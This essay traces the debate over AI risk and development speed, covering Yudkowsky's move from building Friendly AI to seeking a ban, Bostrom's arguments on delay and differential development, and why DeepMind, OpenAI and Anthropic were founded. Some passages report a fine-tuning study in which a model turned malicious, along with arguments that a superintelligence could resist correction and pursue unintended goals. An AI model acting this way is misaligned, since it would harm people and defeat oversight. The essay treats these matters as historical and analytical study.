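On January 1, 2000, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed an institution to bring about superintelligence. The plan was to give away the source code of an early AI to start an industry. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the note announcing the plan, set a target date of 2010. In July, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money. He soon marked much of the plan obsolete, including the idea that an industry was necessary.

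His doubts began within about eight months. At first he treated the design of a moral AI as insurance, in case life turned out to be meaningless and the machine had no moral truth to discover. This let him work on the problem full time without admitting that his earlier argument had failed.

The main product of that work was *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length report that the institute published in June 2001. In it, Yudkowsky treated benevolence as something engineers would have to design. He proposed making "Friendliness" the AI's highest goal, so that its other goals, including self-improvement, would matter only as means to it. The AI would also regard its programmers' description of Friendliness as an imperfect account of what they meant. It would therefore treat a correction as information about its goal, whereas a machine whose goal was defined by the original wording would have a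 reason to resist the change.

Researchers still want AI systems to accept correction in this way, but the report gave no working method for building such systems. Yudkowsky has since said on his website that everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier is obsolete.

The idea that intelligence and goals can vary independently survived. In 2012 Bostrom named it the orthogonality thesis, which he stated as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks those that lead towards a win. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same search will be just as good at finding the quickest way to lose. A superintelligence might likewise understand human morality perfectly and use that understanding only to predict what people will do.

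Some philosophers reply that a mind that fully understood suffering would want to prevent it. Even if they are right, developers would need some assurance that the machine would understand suffering before it was powerful enough to do harm. The economist Bryan Caplan, answering a list of claims from Yudkowsky, conceded that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the rest of the thesis too full of jargon to judge (Caplan 2016).

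The thesis is about which minds are possible, not whether developers are likely to build a malign one. Today's systems learn from human writing, so they may pick up human values along with human knowledge. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A little training had changed how it treated people while leaving it fluent and capable, much as the thesis would lead one to expect. But the training had covered only one bad habit, and the malice spread far beyond it. That suggests that values in such models are linked, and the effects of good training might spread in the same way.

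### What he held himself responsible for

Yudkowsky dates his full change of mind to late 2002, when he asked what his 1997 plans would really have done. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, he recalls that he had no code and had come nowhere near building anything. He decided that claiming to have almost destroyed the world would be too proud, because it would exaggerate his importance. But he did not think his lack of progress excused him, because he "had proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and fire it at his own head. He also blamed himself for not revising his beliefs for six years.

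Yudkowsky had told himself, as others still did, that if he stopped to work on safety, less careful projects would build superintelligence first. By 2008 he thought that people who say this can vividly imagine a rival beating them but not their own machine killing everyone. Being the best of the available projects would not save them, he argued, because the problem is equally hard however badly their competitors are doing. The only rule that would have protected him was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

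That rule works if waiting is tolerable. In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that waiting would end in a nanotechnological war, and someone who believes that cannot simply wait. His later answer is that people who don't understand a danger cannot estimate the penalty for their ignorance, so their arguments for taking the risk deserve little trust. This is a strong argument against his earlier position, but it also applies to estimates of the harm from waiting, which the same ignorant people make.

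Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on the essay that it was risky to solve Friendliness before building anything, because without a concrete design researchers would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on this order would be unlikely to finish first. Another commenter replied that there is no point in building a machine sooner if you don't know it is safe.

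Legg's first point has held up well. Alignment researchers now spend much of their time on experiments with large models that nobody had in 2008. Yudkowsky eventually agreed with the second point too, but unlike Legg, he concluded that if making superintelligence safe takes longer than building it, nobody should be building it.

### From a careful project to a worldwide ban

It took him another twenty years to reach that conclusion. After 2002 he still wanted to build a superintelligence, once he knew how to make it Friendly. In a December 2002 message, which one of the 2008 commenters quotes, he said he would also like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, but that it would take at least $100 million a year and nobody was offering it.

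The institute's stated purpose changed before its hope of building superintelligence did. In a December 2004 mailing-list reply, Yudkowsky called his former belief in the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences a mistake. By 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe. The institute worked mainly on the mathematics of how an ideal agent would reason and choose, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky did not yet expect governments to help. In a 2016 Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law could delay AI for long.

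In 2020 the institute reported that its main line of research had largely failed. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, politicians became willing to discuss the subject. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. The institute's leaders concluded that year that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time. In January 2024 they announced that they would put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

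Yudkowsky did not expect a pause of a few years to be enough. He hoped a long pause would give scientists time to make people more intelligent, and that those people could later solve alignment. This revived a suggestion he had made in 2002. His opinion of the law had changed more. By then, the scarce chips that the draft treaty relies on had also made a ban look more practical.

He made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with Nate Soares, the institute's president. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves as its developers want, but nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants, though humans later invented contraception. They think a superintelligence trained in the same way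 would probably have goals its makers never intended and would use the Earth's resources to achieve them. They propose that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

This argument's weakness is its near-certainty. Developers can test a system, look inside it and train it again, whereas evolution worked without inspection or foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that those tests happen while the system is too weak to resist, and that nobody will get a second try with the first system able to overpower humanity. That is a serious reason for fear, but it doesn't show that every attempt must fail. In a reply to the book, Bostrom pointed out that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will die anyway, which was also the young Yudkowsky's complaint.

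A reader of the 2008 essay asked how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking. It is fair to ask the same about the book, since he is about as sure of disaster now as he once was that superintelligence would be benevolent. But if he was wrong in 1997, getting his way might have killed everyone. If he is wrong now, the ban he wants would deny people the benefits of superintelligence for as long as it lasted. Around sixty million people die each year, and superintelligence might have saved some of them. That would be a terrible loss, but a later generation could still lift the ban.

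### Whether the warnings sped up AI

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when few took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

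There is good evidence that Yudkowsky made the introduction that led to DeepMind's funding. In 2006 he, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Thiel was also a major donor to the institute. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis attended the summit in 2010. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major backer. We can only guess what would have happened without the introduction. Legg had already written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Hassabis recalls planning his approach to Thiel well in advance, so they would probably have found another way to reach him. It's less clear who else would have funded such a project in 2010 if Thiel had turned them down.

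Altman knows his own motives for helping to start OpenAI, but he didn't explain what part Yudkowsky played. In 2015 he was recommending Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which draws on Yudkowsky's work, so some of the influence may have been indirect. Altman was also teasing an opponent by implying that OpenAI's fiercest critic helped to create it. His remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced him, but weak evidence that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else.

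A warning could have this effect because, to persuade people that superintelligence would be dangerous, Yudkowsky first had to persuade them that it was possible and would be immensely powerful. An ambitious listener could accept all of that and still decide that the right people could manage the danger. The institute had encouraged that idea for years, because its own plan was for careful people to build superintelligence before careless people did.

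But modern AI took more than money and ambition, and its technical foundations came largely from people outside this circle. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students showed how well neural networks trained on chips made for video games could recognise images. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nobody has shown that either group was responding to Yudkowsky, whose early plans relied on quite different methods.

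Nobody has produced a credible estimate of how many months or years sooner superintelligence will arrive because of Yudkowsky's warnings. Anyone making one would also have to weigh that speedup against the warnings' role in bringing many of the first alignment researchers into the field and helping to create the campaign for a ban. Without him, Google would probably still have had the transformer in 2017, but it might have had no OpenAI to compete with and less reason to rush out a chatbot.

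## Bostrom's case for safety before speed (from 2002)

Yudkowsky stopped favoring haste because he found a flaw in his own reasoning. Bostrom, writing at Oxford in the same years, reached a similar priority through arithmetic, starting from a premise that seems to require as much haste as possible.

### What a second of delay costs

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the fact that stars are burning with nobody to use their light. An advanced civilisation could spread to other galaxies and use that energy to support happy lives, so every year in which it fails to do so costs the lives people could have lived there. Bostrom estimates this cost for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to have about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that computers built around each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind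 takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then hold

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second costs about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he also gives a figure for biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, every second of delay still costs more than ten trillion lives.

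A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would therefore seem to have nothing better to do than speed up technology. Bostrom concludes otherwise, because a delay forfeits only the lives that people would have lived during it, whereas extinction forfeits all of them. He puts the value of one percentage point less existential risk at more than 10 million years of delay. He doesn't show the steps, but they are short. Suppose the galaxies stay usable for *L* years and produce about the same value in each. A delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*L* of the total, while an extra percentage point of survival gains 1 percent of it. These are equal when

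*d* = 0.01 × *L*,

and galaxies last for billions of years, so *L* is at least a billion and *d* at least 10 million. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

This result depends on giving the distant future nearly the same weight as the present. Bostrom thinks his estimate of the waste would hold even with some discounting of future lives, but the 10-million-year figure would not. If people gave each year's well-being 1 percent less weight than the previous year's, *L* would in effect shrink to about a hundred years, and a percentage point of risk would be worth only about one year of delay. Utilitarians commonly reject such discounting because they think a life matters just as much if it is lived later.

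According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on a site where people discuss how to do the most good, later writers typically use Bostrom's phrase for what is lost by never expanding, rather than by expanding late. That usage reflects his conclusion, which ranks safety above speed, more than his title. But the conclusion doesn't settle whether going slower is safer. Someone who expects less careful developers to catch up can accept the paper's whole argument and still want to hurry.

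### Counting only the living

Those calculations take what Bostrom later called the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of possible future people. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes this view as placing great value on creating new people, provided their lives are worth living. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of existing people. Bostrom's 2003 version also includes people who will come to exist whatever we do, but this makes little practical difference. Any policy that matters much for the future also changes who meets whom and which children they conceive, so almost no one who lives in the distant future would have existed whatever we did.

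If only people already alive count, extinction is bad because it cuts their lives short. In 2003 that would have meant about six billion people losing an average of 40 years each. Bostrom thought this made extinction comparable in scale to world poverty, hunger and disease, and that a person-affecting utilitarian might reasonably work on any of them.

But some people now alive might survive long enough to benefit from the technology. Bostrom argued that, given forecasters' poor record, putting the chance of this below about 1 percent would be overconfident. Those people might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds, so they would have far more than 40 years to lose. They would lose this future if humanity went extinct or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh safety against speed, while an impersonal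 one should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

If only people already alive count, a one-year delay around 2000 had to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.9 percentage points to make up for that year's deaths. On the impersonal view, a reduction about nine million times smaller would have been enough. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore disagree about whether a delay that cuts the risk by half a percentage point is worthwhile. Bostrom did not publish a detailed calculation of the best time to go ahead until 2026.

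### Putting protective technology first

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), published a year before the paper on waste, mainly surveys possible existential catastrophes, from nuclear war to a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could affect how fast different technologies advanced and perhaps which came first. One of his closing recommendations was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones.

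Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. Engineers might build bacterium-sized robots that copy themselves and could consume the biosphere. They might also build a worldwide defence that would work like an immune system and destroy such robots. If the robots come first, anyone who has them could destroy the world until the defence is ready. Bostrom expected this to happen by default, because the robots looked easier to build. He wanted countries to restrict the technology until the defence worked and, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused.

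He then applied the same reasoning to superintelligence and favoured developing it early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers "at some point no matter what", and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

Suppose superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and nanotechnology 10 percent, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the risk is 28 percent. Superintelligence should therefore come first, unless hurrying to build it would raise its risk above 28 percent. Bostrom doesn't mention that condition in the passage,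 and most of the later debate about acceleration has been about how much risk hurrying would add.

The physicist Michael Nielsen went through the passage line by line in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). He objects that superintelligence would make nanotechnology more dangerous if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective. In 2002 many people were publicly worried about nanotechnology and few about AI, and he wonders whether people classify as protective whatever might help against the threat they heard about most recently. He also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. Still, Nielsen has come to find it plausible that humanity will need superintelligence to protect itself, a prospect he calls unsettling.

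### Dangers of waiting and dangers of changing

In the strategy chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discusses the objection that cutting funds for a dangerous line of research is futile because somebody else will do the work. He observes that scientists almost never say this about an increase in their own funding, although the extra money would also be wasted if the work would get done anyway. He suspects that self-interest explains the difference.

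The chapter also separates two kinds of danger. A state risk accumulates while the world stays in a given condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect it. A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from passing into a new condition, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the passage takes. The entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human inventions, but nuclear arsenals are a human invention that remains dangerous every year they exist.

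Superintelligence could reduce many state risks, for instance by finding ways to deflect asteroids or stop pandemics. People remain exposed to these risks each year without it, which is a reason to hurry. But creating superintelligence is itself a transition risk, and delay reduces that risk only if people use the time to prepare. If nobody worked on alignment during a ten-year delay, the transition would be as dangerous as before, and people would have faced the state risks for ten more years.

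Bostrom judged the state risks to be small in comparison. In *The Precipice* (2020), his colleague Toby Ord later guessed that humanity had about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century, with a 1 in 10 chance from AI and only about 1 in 10,000 from natural causes. The risks other than AI then total about 7 percent a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If superintelligence would end all those other dangers, a year's delay is worthwhile on the impersonal view only if it makes the transition safer by at least that much. Alignment researchers would meet this threshold if they reduced a 10 percent risk to 9.3 percent over a ten-year delay. Ord's figures are educated guesses, but the other dangers would have to be many times larger than he thinks to justify much haste by themselves.

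### Faster chips and copied brains

Bostrom thought faster computer hardware was probably unwelcome on the impersonal view. *Superintelligence 27*, the notes for one session of Katja Grace's online reading group on his book, lists his reasons. Better hardware brings superintelligence sooner and lets developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they have built. It may also leave an overhang, a stock of unused chips that makes the eventual jump in capability more sudden. And it gives a better chance to small projects, which Bostrom expected to be less careful. One possible benefit is that a sudden jump might leave one project in control and so end the race.

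His fear of brute force has held up well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, reports that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. Much of AI's progress has come from this growth, and developers still can't read a system's goals from its parameters. He was less right about small projects, because almost no one can now afford to build the leading systems. But Nielsen notes that tiny teams can often outperform such systems a few years later.

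Bostrom also asked whether it would be better to copy a human brain into a computer before building superintelligence from scratch. Such an emulation might be easier to understand than an AI and might inherit human values. However, humans are often not very nice, and nobody knows how an emulation would behave once modified. Engineers trying to copy a brain might also learn just enough to build an AI that uses some of the brain's methods but lacks human values.

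Even if emulation succeeded, AI might follow later, and humanity would then have to survive two transitions. If emulation carried a 10 percent risk and AI a 20 percent risk, emulation would have to lower the AI risk to about 11 percent to keep the total risk from rising. Bostrom thought emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition but left the total effect unclear, so someone who wanted to fund the safer technology first would not know which laboratory to support.

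### What the book's readers objected to

In *Superintelligence 27*, Kenzi Amodei objected that Bostrom had underestimated the danger of waiting. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, yet nobody has seen a sign of an alien civilisation. Something must almost always prevent life from spreading through space, an obstacle known as the Great Filter. It may be in our past, if life hardly ever begins, or in our future. A hostile superintelligence is a poor candidate for a future filter, because it would probably spread through space itself, and we would see it. Amodei concluded that people should worry less about AI and more about whatever else might destroy them first, including dangers nobody has thought of.

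One reader replied that a superintelligence could kill everyone and then not expand into space. In 2018, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord gave a more damaging reply. They calculated that, given how little scientists know about the origin of life, there is a substantial chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. If so, the lack of any sign of other civilizations can be explained without a future catastrophe, and it is only a weak reason to hurry.

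Amodei also doubted Bostrom's suggestion that existing hardware was good enough for many of its social benefits, since people in the 1800s could have wrongly thought they had enough machines. This is a fair warning about what slower progress might lose us, but it doesn't address Bostrom's worry that faster hardware would bring superintelligence before anyone was ready.

The notes also warn that long, detailed arguments of this kind may be brittle. If a conclusion needs five steps and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, all five will be right only about a third of the time. Bostrom's case against faster hardware is less brittle because he gives several separate reasons, and some can fail without undermining the rest. His verdict on brain emulation is more brittle because the considerations on each side nearly cancel out.

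Bostrom argued that the person-affecting view favours speed because people now alive will die without advanced technology. But once they have a reasonable chance of very long lives, they would lose much more in an existential catastrophe, so they should be more careful about trading safety for speed. A medical breakthrough against ageing, made without superintelligence, would therefore weaken the person-affecting case for haste.

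### Defensive accelerationism

In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, turned Bostrom's idea about ordering into a programme for technologists. His essay "My techno-optimism" replied to a manifesto the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just published, which called for faster technological progress in general. Buterin agreed that most technology is good and that delaying it does great harm, but he thought AI was different because it could end human control of the world or kill everyone. He proposed accelerating technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and called this "d/acc", for defensive accelerationism. The "d" could also stand for "decentralised" or "democratic".

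His examples include air filters that stop infections, early detection of new diseases, more secure software and systems that let readers add corrections to misleading posts. These protect people without needing an authority to decide who is trustworthy. In 2002, Bostrom was more willing to rely on such an authority. He listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, and thought advances that helped attack and defence equally were useful in the hands of "countries we identify as responsible".

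Defences of this kind would help most against people who misuse AI. An air filter works against an engineered virus whether a terrorist or a machine designed it, but a superintelligence could look for a weakness that nobody had thought to defend. Buterin seems to have accepted this. He still favoured accelerating work on filters and vaccines, but in January 2025 he suggested a way to slow AI if milder rules proved insufficient: governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

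It is also hard to agree on what counts as defence. Nielsen cites the missile shield that President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. It would have protected Americans, but analysts feared that a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first. He makes a similar point about devices that connect brains to computers. Buterin hoped these would help people keep up with AI, but a company or government might use them to control people. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious, yet disagree about what it is. He recommends independent and repeated assessments of whether a technology really reduces risk.

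### What can be left for superintelligence to solve

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the all-or-nothing view that people need to solve only alignment and can leave every other danger for an aligned superintelligence to handle later. They expect AI to take over much of scientific research and compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people and institutions still think at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

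They agree that some problems can wait. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better. They think people can largely leave nanotechnology alone for now too, because they expect it to come late in the process. Nanotechnology was Bostrom's leading example of a danger that early superintelligence would reduce.

Other problems will arrive before anyone has a superintelligence to help with them. For example, a small group might use a less capable AI to take over a country. If the group succeeded, a later superintelligence could not simply restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

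Some solutions are also available only before superintelligence is built. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything, so they could agree in advance to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and a superintelligence might not speed up the negotiations much.

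MacAskill and Moorhouse want some kinds of AI sooner, including systems that check arguments, make forecasts or advise officials. They think that getting such help even a few months earlier could be very useful. They don't claim that rapid progress is worse than slow progress. Their proposal applies differential development within AI by accelerating particular uses, most of which don't require anyone to train a more powerful model.

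### Research that makes AI both safer and stronger

The ordering idea is hardest to apply to alignment research, because a method that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person repeatedly choose between two short video clips. They meant the method for goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The same method helped make ChatGPT, released that November, a product that millions of people wanted.

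Suppose superintelligence is eight years away and solving alignment will take ten. If a discovery takes a year off both, alignment will still be two years late, and everyone will have one year less to prepare in other ways. If it takes three years off alignment and one off superintelligence, both will be ready in seven. Research that advances both therefore helps to the extent that it speeds up alignment more than superintelligence. Nobody can measure that difference in advance, and researchers who enjoy the work, or companies that profit from it, have a motive to overestimate it.

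In 2023, Christiano defended his work by arguing that it had sped up AI only modestly, that other people would soon have done something similar, and that more ambitious alignment research needed it as a first step. Companies did have a commercial reason to look for such a method. But if they would soon have found it without him, he also brought its safety benefits forward by only a short time.

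## Founders who set out to build what they feared (from 2010)

Christiano's co-authors on the backflip experiment included Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who later left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Legg and Amodei each helped start a company to build a technology he thought might end in catastrophe, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk did the same with OpenAI. All of them had to explain why adding another developer would make the world safer, when it might instead bring the danger sooner.

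### DeepMind and Legg's chicken-and-egg problem

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with backing from Thiel. In 2011 Legg answered a LessWrong member's questions about the risks of AI, in an interview that NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* calls revealing and very candid. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%.

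Legg's reason for building it anyway was much the same as the one he had given Yudkowsky in 2008, that safety research needs something concrete to work on. He now called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", since researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was. A reader objected that researchers can study a range of designs, and check which are safe, without building any of them. Even if Legg was right, his argument justifies building only systems weak enough to study safely, and it doesn't establish when to stop.

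In the interview, Legg warned that an arms race might follow if large companies or governments "start to secretly panic", but he made no promise about speed. Hassabis later said he had always imagined that developers would pause as they neared human-level AI to examine their systems in minute detail. A company can do that by itself only if it is well ahead, and the arms race Legg feared would take away its lead.

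### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn start-up-style rewards if it worked. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". Tech Emails, an online archive, has collected the email with other documents from their later lawsuit.

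Three months earlier Altman had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He didn't explain in his email why the threat would be smaller with someone other than Google in front, but Musk did in later messages. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to Fortune (2023), he wanted OpenAI to be a counterweight to Google. In 2017 two of his co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and gave it as a reason not to let him control OpenAI either.

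Musk also thought DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years would likely pass 10 percent, and he told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Groves had reasoned much the same way about the Germans. Overestimating competitors is prudent for a company that only wants to win, but it is dangerous for people who also fear the race, because each competitor that does it will move faster than the facts require.

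The founders' early promises were about safety and ownership more than speed. Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement" and that the project would aggressively support all regulation. He planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, but these would not have limited how fast OpenAI developed it. OpenAI came closest to limiting its speed in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to success and help it instead.

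OpenAI affected the field before it had done any research. On the day it launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counter-offers to everyone he had recruited, so OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000.

Later entrants used much the same reasoning. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. That July he launched xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, whose only intended product is a safe superintelligence. The company promised to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

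### Anthropic and the case for frontier research

Amodei began as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the fastest route to new medicines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls that he began working on AI's risks in 2016 and found no easy answers, which left him with a "haunting question" about whether he should be in the field. He decided that the odds of disaster depended on how developers built AI, and were not fixed like those of a throw of "grim cosmic dice". He and his co-founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said they had not felt that OpenAI's leaders were taking the problem seriously.

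Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the company's fullest early statement of its reasons. It concedes that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and that the results could be catastrophic. Anthropic nevertheless thought it had to build large models, for several reasons. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as having one AI criticise another's answers, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's reliability changes as models grow. Finally, if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to provide convincing evidence of the danger.

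These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but weaker reasons for their employer to train those models, because a developer can also give outsiders access. Anthropic replied that safety research wasn't enough, and that the world also needed an organisation that could quickly put the results into real products. Even so, its 2023 argument is for staying near the front. It warns against confining safety researchers to systems "far behind the frontier", and a company a few months behind the leader could avoid that.

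Anthropic promised more restraint about speed than its predecessors. It said that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and it had reserved its first Claude model for safety research in 2022. It also said that if alignment proved close to impossible, its role would be to warn the world so that AI development could stop. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, believed after talks with Amodei that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capability, and the writer Gwern Branwen reports the same impression from a conversation in October 2022. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as more advanced than any model then available.

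Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Neither he nor the 2023 statement specifies a result that would change the company's mind.

### The race to the top

By November 2026 Amodei was giving a different reason for being at the front, which was to influence other companies. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", one company adopts a safety practice, shows that it is workable, and gains enough from it that competitors copy it. The term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. If competitors copy its practices, Anthropic can reduce the danger from systems it didn't build, even if it doesn't win.

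Hiring is the channel Amodei describes in most detail. When candidates accept a job because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers can have a similar effect. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that many of Anthropic's precautions also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which helped it win business from large companies. Regulators can also turn a voluntary practice into an expectation for everyone. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like an employee's, and the White House accord later that month called for similar steps across the industry.

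Amodei's best-documented example is the responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies all followed within a few months. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, but Google DeepMind took until May 2024 and Meta until February 2025. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators could also explain why the frameworks resemble one another. The dates partly support this. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and DeepMind's framework came out days before a summit in Seoul at which sixteen companies promised to have one. Anthropic may still deserve part of the credit, since its policy gave governments a working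 example of what to ask for.

The hiring evidence comes only from Amodei, and it shows that competitors took an interest but not that they changed what they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but suspects that some candidates offer whatever praise they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead other companies about what attracts people.

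Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. Amodei admits that although a leader has more influence over its competitors, "being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he accepts that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could therefore pursue it from second place. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and if he is right, companies that copy them will have gained too little safety to make up for the extra speed.

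Only some practices can spread in this way. Competitors have a reason to copy a precaution that makes a chatbot more dependable, because it pays for itself. Delaying the training of a profitable model for a year would attract few customers, though it might do more for safety than everything else on the list. Companies would probably adopt such a precaution only if a government required it of all of them. Anthropic's record on supporting regulation is mixed. In 2024 it opposed California's main AI safety bill until legislators weakened it, then gave the amended version only lukewarm support.

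### How competitors make one another less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a race can make its participants less careful. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more than risk-taking.

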